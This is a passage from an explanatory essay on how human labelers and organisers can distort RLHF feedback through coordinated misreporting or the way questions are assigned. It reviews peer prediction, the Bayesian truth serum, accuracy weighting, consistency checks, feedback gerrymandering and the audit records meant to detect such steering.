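Even honest work reveals only what each person likes best, so the machine can miss a good compromise. Fickinger and colleagues therefore describe a second scheme, in which the machine works with each person in turn and gives her the reward for an action only the first time she chooses it. Since people prefer to get rewards sooner, they choose the actions in order from best to worst. The machine then scores the actions as Nauru scores candidates in elections, with 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and picks one with probability proportional to its points. About half the time, it stops early and picks an action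 at random instead. With m actions, the highest possible welfare is at most on the order of √(m log m) times what this scheme achieves, however many people take part. But the machine must be able to withhold the results of people's own work, which few would accept.

Some feedback on chatbots already has consequences for the person who gives it. A programmer who accepts a coding assistant's suggestion has to run the code, and someone who sends an email drafted by a model has to answer for it. Records of what people keep, edit or throw away are therefore harder to fake than ratings. People's reputations can also be at stake. Fickinger and colleagues argue that the pranksters would not have corrupted Tay if it had learned from people's work accounts. Votes on Arena or compar:IA, comparisons by hired labelers and answers in public-input exercises have almost no such consequences for the people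 who give them.

Stakes affect what people report. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes an experiment in which people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when the question was hypothetical, while a group that had to hand over the money gave 44%.

However, a person's use of a model shows only what she wants from it for herself. Many disputes are about how a model should answer other people, for example when they ask about abortion or how to make weapons. Someone who wants the model to refuse such requests can't show this through her own use. A faction that cares about what a model tells millions of strangers therefore has a very low β.

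### Paying for answers that fit with other people's

When answers have no natural consequences, a developer can create some by basing each labeler's pay on how her answers relate to other labelers' answers. The simplest version pays people for agreeing, but that gives them a reason to hide unusual knowledge. In Lehmann's example, someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture can expect to earn more by writing "lynx", because others are more likely to write that. Peer prediction methods try to avoid this problem.

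Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a scoring rule for the comparisons used in RLHF. Suppose one labeler compares responses a and b, a second labeler compares b with another response, c, and a third labeler compares a with c. If the first labeler says a is better than b, she earns 2 points when the others' answers rank a above c and c above b, and loses 2 when they rank b above c and c above a. Otherwise she gets nothing. If she says b is better, the gains and losses are reversed.

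If she prefers a, she has some reason to think others do too. Suppose she expects the second labeler to prefer c to b 60% of the time and the third to prefer c to a 40% of the time. An honest answer then earns her 2 × (0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.4 points on average, and a lie loses her 0.4. Chen and colleagues tried the formula on 249 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. More than 75% of them would have earned a positive amount if everyone answered honestly, compared with about half if everyone answered at random.

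They chose these people for their similar backgrounds, because the method assumes that labelers have similar tastes. If most of the others belong to an opposing faction, the labeler may expect them to prefer c to b only 40% of the time and c to a 60% of the time. She would then expect to lose 0.4 points by answering honestly and gain 0.4 by lying. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail for polarised questions such as political opinions, where groups have the most reason to misreport.

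The Bayesian truth serum, which the economist Drazen Prelec published in 2004, copes better with minority views. It asks each person for her own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. Her answer then scores

log( share of people who gave it / average predicted share )

using the geometric mean as the average. Answers that are more common than people predicted score well. (A separate score rewards accurate predictions.)

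Suppose a minority wants a chatbot to mention financial aid. Its members expect 15% of people to share their view, and everyone else expects 5%. A member who trusts her own estimate expects the average prediction to be about 6%, because most people underestimate how many share her view. If the shares turn out as she expects, her honest answer scores log(0.15/0.059), or 0.93. Siding with the majority would score −0.09, because she expects that view to be less common than people predict.

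This guarantee is weaker than strategyproofness, because honesty is best only for a person who expects everyone else to be honest. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) lists further conditions, including a large group and a common prior, meaning that people would all make the same predictions if they set aside their own opinions. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to language models, calls the common prior unrealistic and proves that a large and diverse pool of participants can make up for its absence. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes that the incentive to be honest also shrinks when everyone already knows how opinion is divided, for instance from published polls.

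Most of these methods give labelers the highest average score for honesty, so a bonus for the top scorers could reward a different strategy. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) found no existing method that rules this out without strong assumptions. The paper's new method rules it out for questions with two possible answers.

The experimental evidence is mixed. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised, a third of which were invented. Some participants got 10 cents for every item they claimed to know, an incentive to exaggerate. Those who were also told that the scoring rewarded honesty, and that the top third would win $25, claimed fewer invented items than people who had no incentive. So a score can outweigh a small payment for lying.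 But Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 methods, points out that most such studies test whether people believe an assurance that honesty pays, and that few test the formula. In one version without the assurance, people did make fewer false claims as they saw their scores. Lehmann still considers the evidence too weak to recommend using the methods yet.

These methods assume people care only about their pay, which is a larger problem for joint training. Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude anyone who wants to distort the ranking. In the example with responses a and b, lying loses the labeler 0.8 points. At five cents a point, a labeler who values her effect on the model at more than four cents would still lie. The developer can raise the payments until they outweigh that motive, much as a larger β does. This may be affordable when each labeler has little influence, but a faction with a lot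 at stake would require large payments.

Coalitions can also make lying profitable. If everyone in Chen and colleagues' scheme reverses their answers, they earn the same as they would have by being honest. The truth serum can even reward a coalition for lying, because outsiders don't expect its false answers. Suppose everyone predicts that 10% of people will choose answer A, and 10% truly prefer it. If another 20% secretly agree to choose A, its share rises to 30% and A scores log(0.3/0.1), or 1.10. If they had been honest, every answer would have scored zero.

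Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers coordinated in this way. They played a simple peer-prediction game over many rounds and soon settled on false reports that paid more, while workers paid a fixed fee were more truthful. The game made coordination unusually easy because players could see the possible payments and learn from earlier rounds.

### More weight for labelers who prove accurate

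Influence itself can be the reward. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, consider a developer that trains a model in repeated rounds, perhaps weekly. In each round, labelers look at pairs of responses and report the probability that the first is better. The developer trains on the weighted average of these reports, releases the model and observes which responses its customers prefer. It then multiplies each labeler's weight by

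1 − α × (average squared error of her reports)

where the error is the gap between her report and the outcome, which is 1 if customers preferred the first response and 0 otherwise. The number α sets how strongly errors count.

If a labeler thinks there is a 70% chance that customers will prefer the first response, reporting 0.7 gives an average squared error of 0.21, while exaggerating to 1 raises it to 0.30. With five labelers and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets α at about 0.12, and a labeler who always reported honestly in such cases would end up with about three times the weight of one who always exaggerated. They also prove that the system's total error exceeds the best single labeler's by an amount that grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average excess per round shrinks towards zero. Equal weights don't achieve this. Their simulations support the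 result, but use randomly generated preferences and outcomes.

The proof assumes that labelers want as much weight as possible over time. This assumption also explains why Hao and Duan find that the median fails to make labelers honest in their model. The median is strategyproof when people want a result close to their own ideal, but the labelers in this model want to be the one whose report the system uses.

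A labeler who wants to change the model would be willing to give up some weight to do it. She could be honest about most pairs and lie about the few that matter to her. Exaggerating from 0.7 to 1 on one pair out of 50 lowers her weight by only about 0.02% compared with honesty. In the last round she has no future weight to protect, so she can lie about everything.

Accuracy in this scheme means agreement with customers, which is reasonable when labelers are predicting something they all hope to get right, such as which summary readers will find clearer. Hao and Duan assume that a labeler's own preference is also her estimate of what customers will prefer, but the two differ when her values differ from theirs. Suppose a labeler strongly prefers b, so that her own preference for a is 0.1, but she knows that 80% of customers prefer a. Her best report is 0.8, which gives an average squared error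 of 0.16, compared with 0.65 if she reports her own preference. The scheme therefore rewards her for predicting the majority's preference and hiding her own.

On a contested question, there may be no outcome to compare labelers' reports with. For example, customers' choices don't settle whether a chatbot should discuss euthanasia. If the developer uses those choices anyway, it has decided that the majority of its customers is right, and it might as well ask them directly. Customers also gain a reason to misreport, because their reactions determine which labelers have influence.

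### Checking answers for signs of lying

Developers can mix in test questions with known answers and drop labelers who get them wrong. They don't have to check every answer, because checking one in twenty and making the reward twenty times as large keeps the average incentive to be accurate the same. Test questions work well for facts and for catching people who click at random. But a strategic labeler has nothing to gain from getting them wrong, so she would answer them correctly and lie about questions of taste or politics, which have no known answers.

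Someone who makes up her answers might contradict herself when a question is repeated, and checking for this doesn't require a known answer. But honest people often contradict themselves too. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked at pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated on a 100-point scale. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and in 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is.

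Some of the differences were extreme. One PRISM participant rated the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the model offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. One person in PluriHarms rated the harm of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100, and that of a similar request in different words at 0. Ghafouri and colleagues think that people often have no settled opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. They argue that carelessness can't explain all of the inconsistency, because people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too.

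With this much noise, a consistency check would mostly flag honest people. Suppose 20 of 1,000 labelers are lying, and a repeated question catches all of them but also flags 20% of the honest ones. Of the 216 people flagged, 196 are honest. A real check would also miss many of the liars. A labeler who adopts a false set of preferences and sticks to it can pass every consistency check, and may look more reliable than someone who is honestly unsure. These checks also miss a labeler who always reads "helpful" as "comforting" when the developer meant "informative".

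Discarding inconsistent labelers can also change what the model learns. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of labelers rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A faction that wanted a stricter model could therefore gain from a consistency filter without lying. The developer can't easily screen out inconsistent labelers in advance, since demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward model.

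Comparing labelers with each other could reveal an unusual individual, but it fails if a large group shifts its answers together. Song, Rolandi and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction*, prove a related limit for measurements of carbon in soil. A landowner paid for storing carbon can dry the soil before the measurement, which makes most sensors read too high. No rule based only on the readings can distinguish this trick from a real increase if every sensor reacts by the same amount, but if the sensors react differently, the pattern of readings reveals it.

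A developer might look for misreporting by comparing several kinds of feedback, such as ratings and everyday use. A faction can easily coordinate its ratings, but to avoid a mismatch, its members would also have to change how they use the model in their daily work. A mismatch would still not prove that anyone lied, because people may sincerely want other people's chatbots to behave differently from their own.

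### Should the rule be secret?

The most effective lie usually depends on the training rule and on what everyone else reports, so a developer could try to hide both. Secrecy makes precisely calculated lies harder, such as a demonstration that exactly offsets everyone else's. It does little against crude lies, such as inflating a group's size, which require almost no knowledge of either. Staff may also leak the secret, or people may infer it by comparing successive versions of the model.

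Developers can also tell people that honesty is in their interest without explaining why, which Lehmann calls the "intimidation method". In the donation experiment, people who received this assurance said they would give 47%, close to the 44% that others actually gave. The assurance worked less well in a study of votes on whether to fund a public good. Support was 40% when the vote was real, 81% when it was hypothetical, and 66% when it was hypothetical but people received the assurance. The assurance may also be false, because peer prediction and the truth serum make honesty the best strategy only if other people are honest and the theory's assumptions hold. Lehmann warns that people who discover this may stop trusting the organiser.

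Under a strategyproof rule, people can truthfully be told that they gain nothing by lying, but keeping the rule secret makes this harder to believe. Someone who can't see the rule may exaggerate out of habit, as she would under an ordinary average. If the rule is public, she or an expert she trusts can confirm that exaggerating won't help her. The rule also has to be simple enough to understand. Lehmann attributes the weak evidence for many existing methods largely to their complexity, since an incentive has no effect on people who can't understand it.

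Publishing the rule also matters in a collective process because participants need some way to check that the organiser counted their answers as promised. If an organiser asked a thousand citizens how a model should behave but kept the rule secret, it could adjust weights or discard inconvenient answers and call this protection against manipulation. This objection is weaker when a company hires labelers, because nobody has promised them a say.

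An organiser can publish the rule but wait until the process closes to reveal which questions were tests, which were repeated, and how each participant answered. These details can then be released with names removed, so that outsiders can rerun the calculation. The delay would make it harder to tailor a lie to other people's answers, but participants could use the published data to plan better lies in later rounds.

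## Can whoever assigns the questions steer the model even when every answer is honest?

An organiser who wants a particular result may be able to get it without anyone lying. Most people have time to judge only a few of the responses in a dataset, so someone has to decide who judges which. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, call this person the collector and ask what a collector who knows how people have answered before can achieve.

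In their example, Alice and Bob each judge one of two chatbot responses, one about health and the other about politics. Alice is stricter than Bob about health, and Bob is stricter than Alice about politics. Suppose each of them calls a response unsafe 60% of the time on the topic they are strict about and 20% of the time on the other. If Alice judges politics and Bob judges health, the expected number of "unsafe" verdicts is 0.4. If they swap tasks, it is 1.2. Both people still judge one response each and answer honestly, but a model trained on their verdicts would learn a stricter standard after the swap.

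Liu and colleagues call this feedback gerrymandering, after the practice of redrawing electoral districts to change who wins.

### How the collector chooses judges

In the experiments, the collector first predicts how each person would judge each new item, starting from how people in general judged similar items and adjusting for how much stricter or more lenient this person was. The collector then picks the assignment with the highest or lowest predicted total, while keeping everyone's workload and the number of judges per item the same. Some designs also fix the demographic mix of each item's judges. The real judgments of the chosen people are averaged for each item and used to train a model that takes only the item's content as input.

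Someone who is equally strict about every topic adds the same amount to the total whichever topic the collector assigns them. The collector therefore gains only from people who, like Alice and Bob, are stricter about some topics than others.

Liu and colleagues simulated this with a hypothetical collector and real judgments from existing datasets. One dataset, DICES, records whether people consider chatbot responses unsafe. Two designs used different splits of a release in which 104 people had judged all 350 items. Two more used 144 people from a larger release with many missing judgments. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, and compared how many new responses it flagged as unsafe after steered and random assignments. The table shows the change relative to six random assignments.

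| Design | Judgments per person | Change in share flagged, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete data, first split | 3 | +63.1 (48.5 to 76.7) |
| Complete data, second split | 3 | +5.0 (0.05 to 12.7) |
| Incomplete data, 144 training items | 3 | +8.9 (5.0 to 13.1) |
| Incomplete data, 432 training items | 9 | +6.1 (−2.6 to 14.1) |

In the first split, a modest change in the training data had a large effect. Compared with the first two random assignments, steering raised the share of "unsafe" verdicts from 35% to 44%, and the share of new responses that the model flagged from 16% to 72%. The model flags a response whenever it estimates the chance of an unsafe verdict at above 50%, so a small rise in its estimates can push many responses past that threshold. Chance alone also made a large difference, since one of those two random assignments led to models that flagged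 nothing and the other to models that flagged 31%.

The threshold can also keep steering from showing up in the model's decisions. In the second split, steering downwards lowered the model's average estimate by 10 percentage points but changed no decisions, because the models trained on random assignments already flagged nothing.

The last result in the table is unreliable. Steering seemed to lower the share flagged by 5.5 points when compared with the first two random assignments, and the sign changed almost entirely because the researchers switched to comparing it with six other random assignments. The second split's result is also borderline, since the interval includes zero when calculated another way.

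The effect was more consistent in the other dataset, in which 48 people had rated the hazards in short road videos. Training used each person's ratings of 18 videos, with three people rating each video. With an image model called ConvNeXt, steering upwards raised the predicted hazard by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, and steering downwards lowered it by 3.5. With six people per video, the shifts were 3.9 and 2.5 points, so doubling the number of raters gave little protection.

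### Tracing the effect to personal histories

The upward- and downward-steered video models differed by 7.04 points. To find the cause, Liu and colleagues changed what the collector knew but kept the current ratings the same.

In the first test, the collector received the wrong person's history for each participant. The intended gap disappeared, and the model meant to give higher scores ended up about 2 points below the other. In the second test, the collector received each person's own history, but with their past ratings shuffled among the videos. The collector could still tell how strict each person was overall, but not which videos they had rated high or low. The gap averaged −0.23 points across two shuffles.

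The gap also grew with the number of past ratings linked to each person, from 2.31 points with 16 ratings to 4.91 with 64 and 7.04 with all 288. In the first DICES split, linking 100 past judgments to each person instead of 10 raised the flagged share by 49 points, even though the collector had the same anonymous judgments to learn from. An organiser could therefore weaken the collector by removing the links between people and their past answers. Replacing names with permanent codes wouldn't be enough, because the collector only needs to know which answers came from the same person.

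### How far honest answers can be pushed

Liu and colleagues also prove that the choice of who answers which question can by itself reverse every majority in a group. In their example, 27 people each rank three options, A, B and C. If everyone answered every question, A would beat B, A would beat C, and B would beat C, each by 15 votes to 12. If each person instead answers only one of the three questions, and each question gets nine answers, a collector who knows everyone's ranking can reverse all three results, each by 6 votes to 3, or produce any other combination of winners. Even if each person answers two questions, the collector can reverse all three results, each by 10 votes to 8.

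The collector can steer the model this way only if the majorities in the full group are narrow enough. The collector can't reverse a majority whose lead is at least as large as the number of people who don't answer the question. But when only nine people in a group of 27 answer each question, 18 don't, so this protects only leads of 18 or more.

The researchers calculated how far a collector who knew every answer in advance could shift the training data using real judgments. In the first DICES split, the collector could have brought the share of "unsafe" verdicts to almost 0% or almost 100%. In the incomplete data, the range was about 71 percentage points, partly because too few eligible people had given the verdict the collector needed on some items.

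A dishonest organiser could get the same majorities by altering people's answers, often with fewer changes than reassigning questions would take. In all 43 feasible cases, reversing the majority on a single item took twice as many changes by reassignment as by altering answers. But participants who checked the records could spot an altered answer, whereas reassignment leaves every answer genuine.

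### Rules that limit the collector

One remedy Liu and colleagues tested is public reservation, in which a public rule that ignores people's judgments fixes some of the assignments and the collector fills in the rest. When the rule fixed half of the 864 assignments in the video task, the gap between the upward- and downward-steered models fell by about 61% for both image models, from 7.04 to 2.76 points for ConvNeXt and from 9.00 to 3.47 for the older ResNet50, with no loss of feedback. The ConvNeXt result deserves more weight because ResNet50 predicted hazards less accurately than guessing the average past rating.

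Fixing every assignment would leave the collector no choice, but the organiser could still cheat by drawing several random assignments and keeping the one it liked best. The random assignments in the first DICES split differed enough that cheating this way could be worthwhile. The organiser should therefore commit in advance to a single draw, in a way that outsiders can check.

Random assignment also makes it harder to match people with questions for good reasons, such as expertise. Academic conferences face this trade-off because reviewers can try to get assigned to particular papers to help or harm them. *Tradeoffs in Preventing Manipulation in Paper Bidding for Reviewer Assignment* (2022) describes an algorithm that limits each reviewer's chance of getting any given paper. With a limit of 50%, it kept 90.8% of the usual match quality on data from a 2018 machine-learning conference.

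Another remedy is a content quota, which fixes how many items of each kind a person judges. If Alice had to judge one political response and Bob one health response, the collector could not swap their tasks. A quota based on response length might not prevent this. In the video task, quotas for four groups of similar videos reduced the gap to 4.99 points, versus 6.54 to 7.38 points with arbitrary groups of the same sizes. On the chatbot responses, grouping by content showed no benefit over arbitrary groups, and in the second split the gap in the share flagged was 24 points larger. A content quota helps only if its categories match the topics on which people disagree, and the organiser may not know those topics in advance.

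Liu and colleagues also tried correcting the video models after training, using a separate set of ratings. Shifting each model's scores to a common average removed most of the difference in average scores, but the share of videos rated highly hazardous was still 5.6 percentage points higher for the upward-steered model than for the models trained on random assignments. Also rescaling the scores left no clear difference. Such a correction works only if the collector doesn't choose who supplies the separate ratings.

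### What strategyproof rules leave open

A strategyproof training rule does not prevent this kind of steering. Kleine Buening and colleagues define strategyproofness by treating the questions each labeler receives as fixed. In the example with 27 people, majority voting gives nobody a reason to answer falsely, yet the collector decides all three results. A group that controls the collection of feedback can therefore steer the model without lying.

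Some rules are harder to exploit in this way. A rule that estimates each labeler's preferences separately will reach much the same estimate whichever responses she judges, as long as she answers enough questions on every topic. But three or nine judgments per person are far too few for that.

The organiser can also steer the model by choosing the group weights. In the earlier example with three responses, group 1 gained by claiming six members instead of three. An organiser who gives that group a weight of six gets the same model without anyone misreporting. Payments don't prevent this, because they only give groups a reason to be honest under whatever weights the organiser has chosen.

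### Choosing the questions

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove that RLHF can favour different responses depending on how often labelers see each pair, even if they all answer honestly. Suppose nine in ten people value response a at 1, b at 0 and c at 6, while the rest value b at 6 and the other two at 0. On average, a is worth 0.9 and b is worth 0.6. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people pick a over b 66% of the time. But they pick a over c only 6% of the time and b over c 10% of the time, because the minority strongly prefers b, so RLHF can favour b over a if labelers mostly compare each of them with c.

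The reward model scores a above b if labelers see all three pairs equally often, but b above a if fewer than about 7% of the comparisons are between a and b. Response c gets the highest score either way, but if it is an expert's answer that the starting model would almost never give, the KL penalty keeps it rare, and training mainly changes how often the model gives a rather than b.

Gölz and colleagues show that the loss from a bad choice of pairs has no upper limit. Nash learning from human feedback avoids this problem. It selects a model whose responses win at least half the time against those of any other model that stays equally close to the starting model. If people pick their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, the best possible model gives people at most 2.34 times the average benefit of the Nash model, however often each pair appears. But the method still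 depends on which response wins each comparison, so a collector who chooses the judges for each pair can still influence the result.

Uneven sampling happens in practice. Gölz and colleagues point out that Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, found that Arena also showed models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta much more often than those from other developers. Neither finding shows that Arena's operators meant to change the ranking.

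### Choosing the participants

The organiser also decides whom to ask. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) describes several groups an organiser could choose, including a chatbot's users, paid study participants, poll respondents and anyone who wants to report a problem. These groups can disagree sharply. Dai cites polling in which Claude users generally viewed AI positively, while a representative sample of Americans generally viewed it negatively. Paid studies typically offer up to $10 an hour, which is less than the minimum wage in 30 US states, and it is unclear how that affects who takes part.

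Drawing people at random from a reliable list limits the organiser's choice of who answers, but the organiser can still remove people afterwards. Ghafouri and colleagues showed that even a filter that seems neutral, such as removing inconsistent labelers, can change the outcome.

Some developers have openly selected people who agree with them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) discusses the example of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI generally turned away labelers who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time, and said that it was training the model to match its researchers' preferences. Coyne considers such screening reasonable when labelers are meant to apply the developer's standards. It makes no sense if they are supposed to represent the public, because the developer would keep control of the result while appearing to hand responsibility to someone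 else.

### What an audit should record

An audit that checks only how many people took part and how much each contributed would miss all of this. Liu and colleagues recommend also recording the assignment rule and what information the collector could see. An audit needs similar records of the organiser's other choices: how it recruited participants and whom it removed, when it set the weights, which questions it dropped, and how often each pair appeared.

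With these records, an auditor could test for steering directly. The auditor would use past judgments to predict the number of "unsafe" verdicts under the actual assignment and under many random assignments with the same workloads. If the predicted total for the actual assignment were higher than nearly all the others, the auditor would have reason to ask the organiser for an explanation.

Testing the finished model on new judgments can also reveal steering, but only if the collector did not choose who made those judgments. Even then, the test can miss a bias common to the whole pool. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that the model will appear accurate if the people who supply the test judgments share a bias with those who supplied the training data.

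Detailed records of who judged what, and how, also carry a risk, because they give a collector the information needed to steer the next round. An organiser could reduce this risk by giving the linked records only to an independent auditor and publishing the rules, the random draws and the totals. It could also keep the records from whoever makes the next assignments.
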